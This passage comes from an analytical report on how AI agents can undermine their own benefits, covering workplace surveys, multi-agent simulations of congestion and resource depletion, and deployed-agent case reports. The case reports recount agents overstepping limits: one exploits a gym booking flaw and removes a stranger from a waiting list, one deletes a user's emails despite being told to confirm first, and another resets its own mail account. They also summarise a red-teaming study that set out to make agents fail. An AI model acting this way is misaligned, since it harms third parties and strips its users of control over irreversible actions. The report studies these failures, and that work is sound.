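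This shows that employees recognise the problem without being prompted, but not how often it happens, because the question asked about standards of behaviour. The answers also describe a harm that measuring time alone would miss. Some people who had received unchecked work said they trusted the sender less and would examine that person's later work more closely, including work that might not need it.

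In the JetBrains survey of a workplace with agents, 55% of the 299 people who answered the question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. Team leads were more likely to have handled such material than other staff (73% against 50%), but they reported no greater benefit from AI. The 1.6-hour figure relies on people's suspicions and may include time they would have spent reading a colleague's work anyway. It is still much smaller than the 10 hours that technical users typically said they saved, so these answers suggest that handling this material offsets part of the time saved, and that the burden falls more heavily on team leads.

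AI can also replace a useful activity that nobody had thought of as work. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes people who skip meetings because an AI note-taker will record the discussion. A project lead at a software company complained that the AI omitted agreed tasks and turned passing remarks into new ones. People who attended the meeting can correct such mistakes, but fewer people can do so when colleagues skip it. These are individual accounts, so they illustrate how the loss could happen but don't show that it is common.

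### Whether the findings conflict

These studies mostly measure different things, and one person's week could be consistent with the findings of several. For example, an employee with a 37-hour contract might work for 33 of those hours and spend the other four on breaks. If AI saves 1 hour 15 minutes on existing tasks, or 3.8% of the hours worked, the employee might then take on two hours of new tasks, using the saved time and 45 minutes of former breaks.

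The Korean survey could record the 3.8% saving, while the Danish records would still show a 37-hour week. An observer like Ye would see the employee taking on a wider range of tasks and shorter breaks. If the purpose was to reduce work, the result was a loss of 45 minutes instead of the expected gain of 75, an offset of 160%. Neither the survey nor the records would show this reversal.

| Evidence | What it measures | Result | Likely mechanism |
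|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Ranganathan's observation | Scope and intensity of work | Both grew | Rebound of unknown size |
| Korean survey | Time saved on tasks | 3.8% among users | Neither rebound nor substitution shown |
| Danish pay and hours records | Earnings and paid hours | No effect above 2% | No reversal in paid hours |
| Danish survey answers | New tasks | More checking and integration; extra work for some non-users | Some substitution |
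| JetBrains survey | Perceived savings and work from colleagues | Large savings, wider scope and extra reading | Possible rebound; partial substitution |
| BetterUp and Microsoft surveys | Poor AI output from colleagues | Common complaint; net cost uncertain | Substitution |

The studies seem to disagree about what people do with the time they save. Suh and Oh infer that Koreans mostly take it as leisure at work. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they put saved time into other job tasks, and fewer than 10% mentioned more breaks or leisure. The Danish survey covered only 11 office and teaching occupations, whereas the Korean one covered the whole workforce, so both could be right for their own samples. The methods may also contribute to the difference, since people may be reluctant to tell a researcher they used the time to rest.

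The Danish figure indicates a rebound only if saving time leads workers or firms to create tasks that would not otherwise have existed. An accountant who uses a saved hour to clear a backlog is doing work that was already waiting, and may go home earlier next month as a result. Ye's observations and the JetBrains descriptions suggest that people do create new tasks, but none of these studies counted tasks before and after in comparable groups, so they can't show how large the rebound is.

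## Experiments on populations of AI agents

Workplace studies can only observe the agents people have already adopted, so they can't show what happens once everyone has one. Researchers can instead fill a simulated world with agents and vary their number, model and instructions. In most of these experiments, each agent acts for itself or an imaginary user, and all of them draw on the same limited resource, such as road space, electricity or fish.

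Agents that each serve their own user can leave all the users worse off. Suppose four agents each hold one token, which they can keep or put into a common fund that doubles the tokens it receives and divides them equally among the four users. If all four agents contribute, each user gets 2 tokens. If one agent keeps its token while the others contribute, its user gets 2.5. Keeping the token earns an agent's user half a token more than contributing, whatever the other agents do. But if all four keep their tokens, each user gets only 1.

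Agents can also fail just by making the same choice, as when the hypothetical visa agents all try one consulate and ignore a quieter one. Selfishness doesn't explain this failure, because any one agent would help its own user by switching.

### Two roads and one warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose between two identical roads once a day for 60 simulated days. A road's travel time in minutes was 20 plus 80 times its share of the drivers. An even split therefore gives everyone a 60-minute trip, and if everyone takes the same road, the trip takes 100 minutes. If p is one road's share, the average trip is

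average time = 60 + 160 × (p − ½)²

Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning switched off. The prompt included the rules, the agent's own trips over the previous five days, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react. The researchers varied the message that all the agents received each morning.

| Daily message | Average share on the busier road | Average trip |
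|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 73% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded | 63% | 64 minutes |
| The same tip with a warning | 96% | 95 minutes |

Without a message, the crowd moved back and forth between the two roads. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road on the second day. All 29 switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 of the 50 agents on the same road.

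The tip worked almost as well as tossing coins, which would give an average of 60.8 minutes. The warning added one sentence saying that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. Nearly all the agents then avoided that road, which made the warning a self-defeating prediction of the kind Merton described.

When 47 agents take one road and 3 take the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. If only one of the 47 switched, its trip would take 26.4 minutes. Few agents switched, and those that did soon went back. In similar runs with 20 agents, an agent changed roads after only 3% of its slow trips but after every fast one. Ezaki and colleagues continued the runs with 50 agents to day 100, and none of the ten groups had escaped the jam by then.

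There is strong evidence that the warning caused the jam in this model's runs, because the two runs in each of ten pairs differed only in that sentence, and the outcome changed in the same way in all ten pairs. But the size of the effect varied widely with the model and its settings.

| Agents | Average trip with the tip | Average trip with the tip and warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 64 minutes | 95 minutes |
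| The same, also shown yesterday's travel times | 80 minutes | 86 minutes |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | – | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | – | 75 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92 minutes | 90 minutes |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini, but the newer GPT-6 Luna jammed one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. With reasoning off, Luna did not jam the road. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the recommended road more often, but added only about 3 minutes to Haiku's trips and 5 to Gemini's. One rewording of the warning cut GPT-5.4-mini's average trip from 95 minutes to 83.

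Traffic improved when only some agents received the warning and the others received yesterday's travel times. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when no agents were warned, 65 when five were warned and 95 when all were warned. About 70% of agents that saw travel times chose the previously emptier road, compared with about 4% of warned agents. If 30% of agents get the warning, the expected share choosing that road is about 50% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%). A navigation service might be able to use this effect by giving its users' agents different advice.

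### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. The average trip took 62 minutes, whether the groups received travel times or the tip and warning. GPT-5.4-mini groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning. If the human groups show what drivers would do without agents, the 96-minute result is a reversal. The comparison is approximate, because the researchers ran the two experiments at different times and the agents had no bonus.

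The people did no better than coin tosses. But some consistently took the emptier road and others consistently avoided it, and these habits roughly cancelled out. This variety is a plausible reason their traffic stayed balanced, though the experiment did not test it separately.

A further 240 people then shared the roads with GPT-5.4-mini agents, all of them receiving the tip and warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | Average trip for people | Average trip for agents | Average for the group |
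|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

In the groups with 15 agents, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, choosing it 95% of the time in the last ten days. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the formula gives trips of 80 minutes for the agents and 40 minutes for the people, which is close to what happened.

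People who drove themselves got to work in almost half the 71-minute average. A city that looked only at the average would miss this difference. A user whose agent was stuck in the crowd would have done better without it. The people's choices helped the agents too, since agents in groups without people averaged 96 minutes. However, Ezaki and colleagues completed some of the mixed groups under rules they had amended after seeing early results, so the experiment needs repeating.

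### Why copies of one model choose alike

Two copies of a model can both work out that they need to differ and still make the same choice. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to answer open questions, such as naming a city. When they rewarded players for giving a different answer from their partner, two copies of a model matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people, even though the models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure.

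Similarity helps agents when they need to agree. When rewarded for matching, copies of a model matched 72% of the time and people 31%. Pairing different models, giving them different personas and raising the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) each reduced matching. The models still matched more often than people did when the goal was to differ.

Predicting what the other agents will do doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that tries to predict its copy is likely to repeat its own reasoning. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to collect items without communicating. The agents predicted their partner's choice with over 90% accuracy when both needed to choose the same item, but only about 30% when they needed to choose different ones.

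Yuan and colleagues largely solved this by giving each agent a public role, such as leader or follower, and having it work out how the roles should divide the items. The agents then completed 99.6% of the tasks, compared with 71.1% when they relied on predicting each other. The role labels alone did not help. A delivery firm could assign roles to its own fleet, but nobody can assign them to the agents of 50 unrelated drivers.

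Some recent models can coordinate without roles, at least in pairs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each model that its partner was a copy of itself and compared the pair's results with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat this benchmark even when the two copies had to choose different actions, while several smaller models came close to the worst possible result. The researchers left the two stronger models out of their team games because of the cost, so these models' success in pairs may not extend to larger groups.

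An agent's advantage may also depend on how many competitors use the same model. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides. Each round, agents on the less popular side gained a point and the rest lost one. A single agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.11 points more per round than the ten running the weaker Flash-Lite. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and when there were six, they scored 0.33 points less than the others.

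Chong and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose each weaker agent leans slightly towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent takes the opposite side with probability q. The stronger agents cancel out the lean when their share of the group reaches

f = 2ε ÷ (2ε + 2q − 1)

Beyond that share, the side they choose becomes the crowded one. With the researchers' estimates of 0.039 for ε and 0.737 for q, the predicted turning point is about 14%, close to the 13% they measured. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because each measurement rests on one to three runs and the prediction could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 25%. The loss with six Pro agents doesn't depend on their skill, since any six agents out of 11 that follow the same rule will tend to form the majority.

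Giving each agent a private random number did not restore the advantage. The Pro agents' choices matched a simple rule based on their numbers 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A developer who wants agents to choose at random should probably build the randomness into the software instead of relying on the model to use a random number it is given.

### Capable agents and scarce capacity

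If a model's skill lies in spotting patterns, more skilled agents could crowd together more. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had small groups of agents decide each round whether to request one unit of a shared supply. With four agents and two units, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested more than the supply in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models did so in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin toss would have done so in 31.25% of rounds.

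This is weak evidence that model size caused the difference, because the runs also varied in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts gave the agents, which had a very large effect. When three agents competed for one unit, cautious agents overloaded the supply in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%, although both groups used large models. Avoiding overload can also mean long waits for a unit. Across the experiments, the longest wait averaged more than 70 rounds for the agents that made the fewest requests.

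Whether more sophisticated agents cause fewer overloads may depend on how much capacity they share. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) tested groups of seven agents sharing a resource with room for one to six of them. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, simple agents that acted independently caused the fewest overloads. When there was more room, populations that used different models and learned from experience almost never caused an overload. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars should use simple software if they share two chargers, and more sophisticated software if they share five.

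In the most elaborate version, the agents formed factions, typically two groups of three and one agent alone. Three cars that arrive together overload two chargers but not five.

The study provides little evidence about models that are capable in the usual sense. Johnson's agents ran on tiny models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, and Johnson used "sophisticated" to describe the population's variety and ability to learn. Johnson also set the simple agents to request places at the rate that matched capacity, which a real device could do only with information about how many others were competing. When places were plentiful, the agents in factions still requested only three or four on average, so they avoided overload partly by leaving places empty.

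In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence on capability. They gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and removed from each model's trades the part that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining part was more similar between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

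If these remaining parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average across N agents is

variance = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Adding agents shrinks only the first term. Ross and colleagues estimated the second term at 0.010 and the variance for a single model at 0.021, so even a very large mixture of these models would remove only about half of that variance.

Acting alike helped in their simulated market when the agents had accurate information. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed the asset's true value more closely. But when all the models read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, replacing every random trader made pricing errors five to seven times as large. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured their willingness to follow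 bad advice. It included only three models, too few to show that greater capability made the errors larger.

### An energy reserve that agents use up

Unlike road space, which is available again the next morning, some shared resources take time to recover. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had four copies of one model share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent managed an electricity user with a surplus by day and a shortage by night, and was instructed to keep that user supplied throughout the run. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but the agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

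After using their own surplus, the four users together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round from the reserve. It held up to 60 kWh and replenished fastest when half full. The scarcity ratio compares the two:

scarcity ratio = total need ÷ fastest possible replenishment

The researchers varied the ratio by changing only how fast the reserve replenished. The reserve could replenish 13.75 kWh a round at a ratio of 0.8, more than the users needed, but only 9.17 kWh at 1.2. The researchers then measured how far the reserve fell below half full on average.

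| Scarcity ratio | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 1.2 | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

All three models started to deplete the reserve once need exceeded the maximum rate of replenishment. When need was 1.2 times that rate, they nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. The users had to buy more than 93% of their expensive backup electricity in the second half of the run, after the agents had protected their supply in the first half.

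The agents could have preserved the reserve by taking less. At a ratio of 1.2, need exceeds replenishment by 1.83 kWh a round, so each agent would have had to take roughly 0.46 kWh less, or under 5% of its user's nightly demand.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what users would do at different levels of patience to find out whether self-interest alone explains the depletion. The discount factor, γ, is how much users value service in the next round compared with service now. Service ten rounds ahead counts for about 60% as much as service now at a γ of 0.95 (0.95¹⁰), and about 35% as much at 0.90.

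With γ at 0.95, the reserve lasted even when each user cared only about their own supply. With γ at 0.90, self-interested users drained it. Their average shortfalls were 35.6% at a ratio of 1.1 and 58.2% at a ratio of 1.2, almost the same as Grok's. The agents as a group therefore behaved like impatient users. Poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve replenishes could produce the same pattern, so the result does not show that the models value the future at any particular rate. The calculations also used the full replenishment rule, while the agents saw only the reserve's current state and expected inflow.

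It is less certain that the users ended up with less electricity overall. Preserving the reserve at a ratio of 1.2 would have meant taking about 44 kWh less from it over 24 rounds. In the runs that drained it, users bought an average of 17 to 40 kWh of backup electricity, depending on the model. Those figures understate the loss because they leave out any demand that the agents switched off, but they don't show that the users were worse off by round 24. The loss from an empty reserve would grow the longer the run continued.

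At the highest ratio, more reasoning reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but made no significant difference to the other two models.

### Talking and making rules

Communication did not reliably prevent starvation in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), where five agents could discuss how to manage a shared fishery for 12 rounds. The experiment tested eight different models, and each agent needed seven fish a round. When the lake could supply plenty of fish, all the agents avoided starvation in 52.5% of runs. In two versions where the fish became scarce, they did so in 5% and 0% of runs.

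Rehm then let the agents write rules as computer code, vote on them and live under those that passed. The success rate rose to 75% when fish were plentiful, though the increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It was still only 5% and 2.5% when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, the lake could not feed all five agents, so some failure was unavoidable. The agents often proposed removing a member so that the rest could eat, but they passed only 1.6% of these proposals when the preview named the member to be removed.

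In the harshest version, longer reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. Giving the agents a starting store of 100 units, which they could vote to share out, raised it by the same amount. Talking and voting therefore don't guarantee that agents will protect a shared resource, and extra supplies may help as much as better deliberation.

### Groups of hundreds

Asking a model for every decision becomes expensive in large groups, so Willis and colleagues had a model describe each strategy in words once and then turn it into a computer program that could play many rounds without further calls to the model. They generated 9,216 strategies from three models, telling the models to favour either the group or the individual user, and tested the strategies in groups of up to 256.

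They also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of others who were earning more. The users played three games, including the common fund described above. The table shows the total payoff at which the populations settled, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Payoff in groups of 4 | Payoff in groups of 64 | Group-minded agents, groups of 4 | Group-minded agents, groups of 64 |
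|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster, which needs half the group to contribute | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource that regrows | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

An agent that contributes to the common fund gets half of its token back in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist, by chance, entirely of group-minded agents. Such groups do well, so other users copy them.

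Before any copying, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini preserved the regrowing resource well at every group size when all their agents had group-minded instructions. With the same instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well in groups of four but reached only 50% of the best payoff in groups of 64. A test with four agents would therefore have overestimated Gemini's performance in the larger group.

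The decline to low payoffs depends on users copying whoever earns most. Real users may stay with a familiar product or care about their reputation, but Willis and colleagues left out both factors. Their agents were also anonymous and could not negotiate.

### From games to deployed agents

Most of these experiments used small or cheap models. Businesses choose cheap models too, so the results are relevant to them, but the results are a poor guide to how the strongest current models behave. They also give no clear reason to expect newer models to solve the problem. Sinishaw and colleagues found that pairs of recent models coordinated well, but agents running GPT-6 Luna at its default setting crowded onto one road.

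The games leave out many of the ways people already manage scarce capacity. A city can charge more for the busier road, and a consulate can assign appointments by lottery. Real drivers also have different destinations and departure times, which would spread them out even if their agents reasoned identically. The experiments therefore probably overstate crowding where such differences or controls exist. They more closely match the hypothetical visa agents, which all try to book the same few appointments at the same time.

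The numbers can't safely be applied to any particular product because they are sensitive to wording. This sensitivity is also a risk in itself, because a company that runs agents for thousands of users may give them all the same instructions, and one badly chosen sentence could change how they all behave at once. Drivers don't share this risk, because they make their own decisions even if they all hear the same traffic report.

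None of the road experiments mixed agents from different companies. Such a mix might balance the traffic, as people's varied habits seemed to. Ballestero and colleagues' results suggest that mixing models would help somewhat, though Ross and colleagues' results suggest it would help less as the models become more capable. A developer could test this before release by running its own agent, with its real instructions, in groups with people and competitors' agents.

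## Case reports from deployed agents

Case reports describe what happened when a particular company or customer used an agent. Simulated drivers can't show this, though they can show how a population of agents might behave. One well-documented case is enough to establish that using an agent can lead to losing its benefit, but not how often this happens, because people report failures selectively and rarely count the uses that went well.

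The table applies the procedure for assigning cases to five reports from 2025 and 2026.

| Case | Intended purpose | Did using AI undermine it? | Mechanism | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff run agents needlessly to climb a ranking of AI use | Faster software development | Partly, by an unknown amount | Goal displacement | High for the mechanism, low for the size |
| AI-written reports flood bug-report programmes | Rewards for reporters; safer software for projects | Yes for rewards in some programmes; no sign of it for safety | Congestion | Moderate |
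| Amazon adds checks to AI-assisted changes after outages | Faster changes to its shopping site | Possibly | Recomplication | Low |
| An agent disables its own email | Handling its owner's email | No, it did the task badly | None (malfunction) | High |
| An agent removes a stranger from a gym's waiting list | A place in a class | No | None (rule-breaking) | High |

### Rankings of AI use

In the spring of 2026, Amazon had internal leaderboards that ranked employees by how much they used its AI tools, and high scorers could earn badges. The Decoder reported that the company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), Amazon said in its announcement that the aim was to raise awareness of how AI could speed up development. The usage score was therefore a proxy for the intended benefit, faster development.

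Some employees then gave agents work that nobody needed. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) cites staff who said colleagues were automating unnecessary activity to raise their token counts. Others admitted to 404 Media, a technology news site, that they cheated, including one whose managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon had told staff that the counts would not affect their performance reviews, but *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several feared managers were watching anyway.

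Both conditions for goal displacement were present, and agents made it easier to raise the score without serving the company's purpose. An employee who wants to inflate a usage score by hand has to keep typing prompts, while an agent can run for hours alone. The agents did what those employees wanted and undermined only the company's purpose.

By early June, Amazon had closed the ranking. The company said the ranking had achieved its goal, but several employees suspected that Amazon closed it because of cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", and acknowledged that the ranking had created extra costs. His message matches the employees' accounts, which makes this the best-supported case of the five.

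The size of the loss is unknown because it depends on how much of the activity was useless and how much working time it took. The money spent on wasted tokens reduces the benefit only if Amazon wanted development to be cheaper as well as faster; otherwise it is a side effect. The ranking may also have done some good. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive. If the ranking led some reluctant developers to a useful tool, development might have been slower without the ranking, even allowing for the waste.

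An employee at Meta built a similar leaderboard called Claudeonomics. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that some staff left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Recorded use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, which would have cost over $1.4 million at the list price Munis used.

These totals don't distinguish waste from useful work. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. The leaderboard's closure is weak evidence that Meta considered it wasteful. Its creator took it down two days after the press reported on it, and said this was because its data had been shared outside the company.

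Amazon now tracks "normalized deployments", which The Decoder describes as AI-generated code that is useful. This measure is closer to Amazon's purpose, but staff could still inflate it by splitting one useful change into several. Amazon also wrote in engineering guidelines published in October that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. By July, other companies had begun to move away from rewarding heavy use. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) attributes this to bills rising without a matching rise in productivity, though its evidence is mostly the impressions of executives and consultants.

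### More bug reports than people can handle

Software projects rely on outsiders to report security flaws, and some pay a reward, or bounty, for each genuine one. AI makes such reports much easier to produce. The effects are best documented for curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions.

During 2025, curl received a growing number of worthless AI-written reports. To discourage them, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He also banned offenders, but they could return under new names, and shaming them in public helped only a little. The project then ended its bug bounty at the start of February 2026.

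Stenberg blames the people who submit unchecked reports more than the AI. His view is compatible with congestion, which also results from people's choices. Long, detailed reports had stopped being evidence of effort, as had cover letters on Freelancer.com.

Better AI did not solve the problem, because bad reports were only part of it. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that the junk had disappeared by the spring and that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had returned to its 2024 level of about 15% or 16%. But reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025. By late May, the rate was four to five times that of 2024, or more than one a day, according to *The pressure* (2026). The maintainers had to examine each report, so accurate ones took up their time as the junk had.

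The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July. It also postponed its next release by two weeks to leave time for reports that might pile up, as Stenberg explained in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he describes almost immediate relief. The maintainers reviewed features that had been waiting and returned to code they had neglected while handling reports.

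This pause comes close to the procedure's test, which is to work out what removing a cause would restore. A summer lull in reports can't explain the relief, because Stenberg was also on other projects' security teams, where reports had hardly slowed. But the maintainers also took holidays, and other unfinished work piled up on GitHub during the month. The pause is therefore good evidence that the reports had displaced other work, but it doesn't show how much.

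Whether this counts as self-defeat depends on whose purpose we mean. The project's purpose is to produce secure software. If it now gets four to five times as many reports as in 2024 and the same share are genuine, the maintainers are confirming four to five times as many vulnerabilities. By that measure AI has helped, and the time lost for new features is a side effect. Security would suffer if the maintainers became too tired or too few to fix the flaws, or if attackers used the same tools to find flaws faster than projects could fix them. Stenberg considers the second danger real, but wrote in August that he would be surprised if the July pause had given attackers an advantage.

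The loss is clearer for people who used AI to earn bounties. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. HackerOne said that AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The programming project Node.js had relied on that fund since 2016, so it paused its own rewards, as it announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

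A reporter who uses AI to find a flaw in Node.js now earns nothing from the programme that once rewarded similar finds. This is a reversal for income from that programme, although reporters may have earned more before it closed and can try others. A better agent would not restore the reward, because there are too few people to make repairs.

The evidence about other projects is weaker. People from 27 of them told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, but he calls his poll unscientific, and those with a problem were more likely to answer. He also infers the use of AI mainly from the wording of reports and from unusually detailed duplicates. Reporters seldom name their tools, so nobody can tell how many used an agent and how many directed an assistant step by step. The duplicates suggest that different people's tools often find the same flaw, much as copies of one model made similar choices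 in the laboratory.

Congestion may also ease once AI has found most of the old flaws. A developer of HAProxy, another widely used program, commented under Stenberg's post that his project was clearing a long backlog and might get fewer reports later. Stenberg is less certain, because programmers keep introducing new flaws when they add features and make repairs.

A later episode has the full count that most case reports lack. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that examines important free software, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The project had asked for the scan, and Stenberg gives its results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

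| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a repair that would have created the flaw | 1 |

The scanner identified a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, so it generally worked. But no user had ever encountered most of these problems, and people still had to check and fix them. Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial. The 11% share of confirmed vulnerabilities isn't directly comparable with the spring figure, because curl had since raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

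### Extra checks after outages

Amazon may also have experienced recomplication. After a series of severe outages on its shopping site, Treadwell told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts. Fortune (2026), citing internal documents obtained by CNBC, reported that he also acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI were not fully established. Engineers could expect more scrutiny of their AI-assisted changes.

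If AI lets engineers write changes faster than they can understand how those changes affect the rest of the site, the added checking is a burden created by recomplication. But an ordinary mistake in a single change can also cause an outage, and then the new checks are a response to malfunction. Telling the two apart would require evidence of whether the site had become harder to maintain.

Whether AI caused an outage can be disputed. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro disrupted a tool for analysing cloud costs for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, and that the same problem could have occurred with any tool or with a person working by hand.

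### An agent that lost its email

Some failures look like self-defeat because the agent destroys what it was supposed to look after. In February 2026, for example, an agent deleted the emails of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, who had told it to confirm before acting. Yue later explained that the agent had lost the instruction because her inbox was so large.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a similar case in more detail. That same month, they gave six agents their own email accounts, lasting memory, a chat service and control of a virtual computer. The agents ran on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5 through OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

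One researcher gave a made-up password to an agent she did not own and asked it to keep the password secret. She later asked it to delete the email about the password, but it had no tool for deleting emails. It proposed resetting the whole account instead, and she approved this twice. The agent then lost access to its mail, and it had not reliably checked that the password was gone.

This case is a malfunction, not a revenge effect, because a revenge effect begins with a success and here the action itself was the mistake. An agent with the right tool, or one that had consulted its owner, would have avoided it. The outcome still resembles a reversal, since the owner wanted an agent that could deal with email and ended up with one that couldn't.

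In another episode, an owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. The volume of mail rose, as in the email rebound, but no colleague had changed their behaviour. The instruction lacked a stopping rule, and limiting the agent to unread messages ended the problem. The same limit would not have stopped the imaginary office worker's 130 replies, because each one answered a new message.

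Getting that instruction right took several days. The agents could schedule their own work, but they rarely did and kept asking people for detailed directions. Anyone who expected to hand over their email immediately would have saved less time than planned. This is a shortfall in the agents' abilities, and it may disappear as the software improves.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures exist, and say they did not try to estimate how often these happen. Their agents also worked in unusually risky conditions, because the researchers deliberately let untrusted people talk to them directly, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against.

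### The fitness class

In August 2026, Australian media reported that a man named Andrew had asked his agent to book a popular gym class. The agent ran Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, according to AusCERT's *Week in review* (2026). It found a security flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Axios reports in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* that when Andrew asked whether the agent could move him up a waiting list, it removed a stranger ahead of him.

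If the purpose was to get Andrew into the class, the agent served it and the offset is zero, since the harm fell on the stranger. But Andrew was shocked, so he presumably wanted a booking within the gym's rules. In that case the agent failed at its task, and there was no success to undo a benefit. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, called the incident a "textbook alignment failure" in Information Age, because the agent had taken the goal literally and escalated.

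Similar behaviour could become self-defeating in two ways if it spread, though neither has been reported. If every member's agent removed the people ahead of its user, no member would keep a place for long, which is an example of congestion. The gym might also start taking bookings only at the front desk, which would be an example of regeneration, like the parking appeals in the imaginary city.

### Which losses become news

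The news story about Andrew's gym booking can't show how common such cases are, because agents may have made a thousand ordinary gym bookings for each one like his, or ten million. The curl project is unusual in counting the useful reports as well as the others.

Reporters also learn of some mechanisms more easily than others. Somebody can announce a deleted inbox or a closed programme, whereas a gradual loss seldom produces an event to announce. None of the five cases is mainly a rebound, but that is very weak evidence about how common rebound is.

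## What testing before deployment can anticipate

A case report can describe a loss only after people have suffered it. To anticipate a loss, a company has to test its agent in conditions that could cause it. Five kinds of test can do this before general release.

| Test | What it varies | What it measures | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent benchmark | The model or its tools | Success at set tasks | The tasks, with no users or competitors present |
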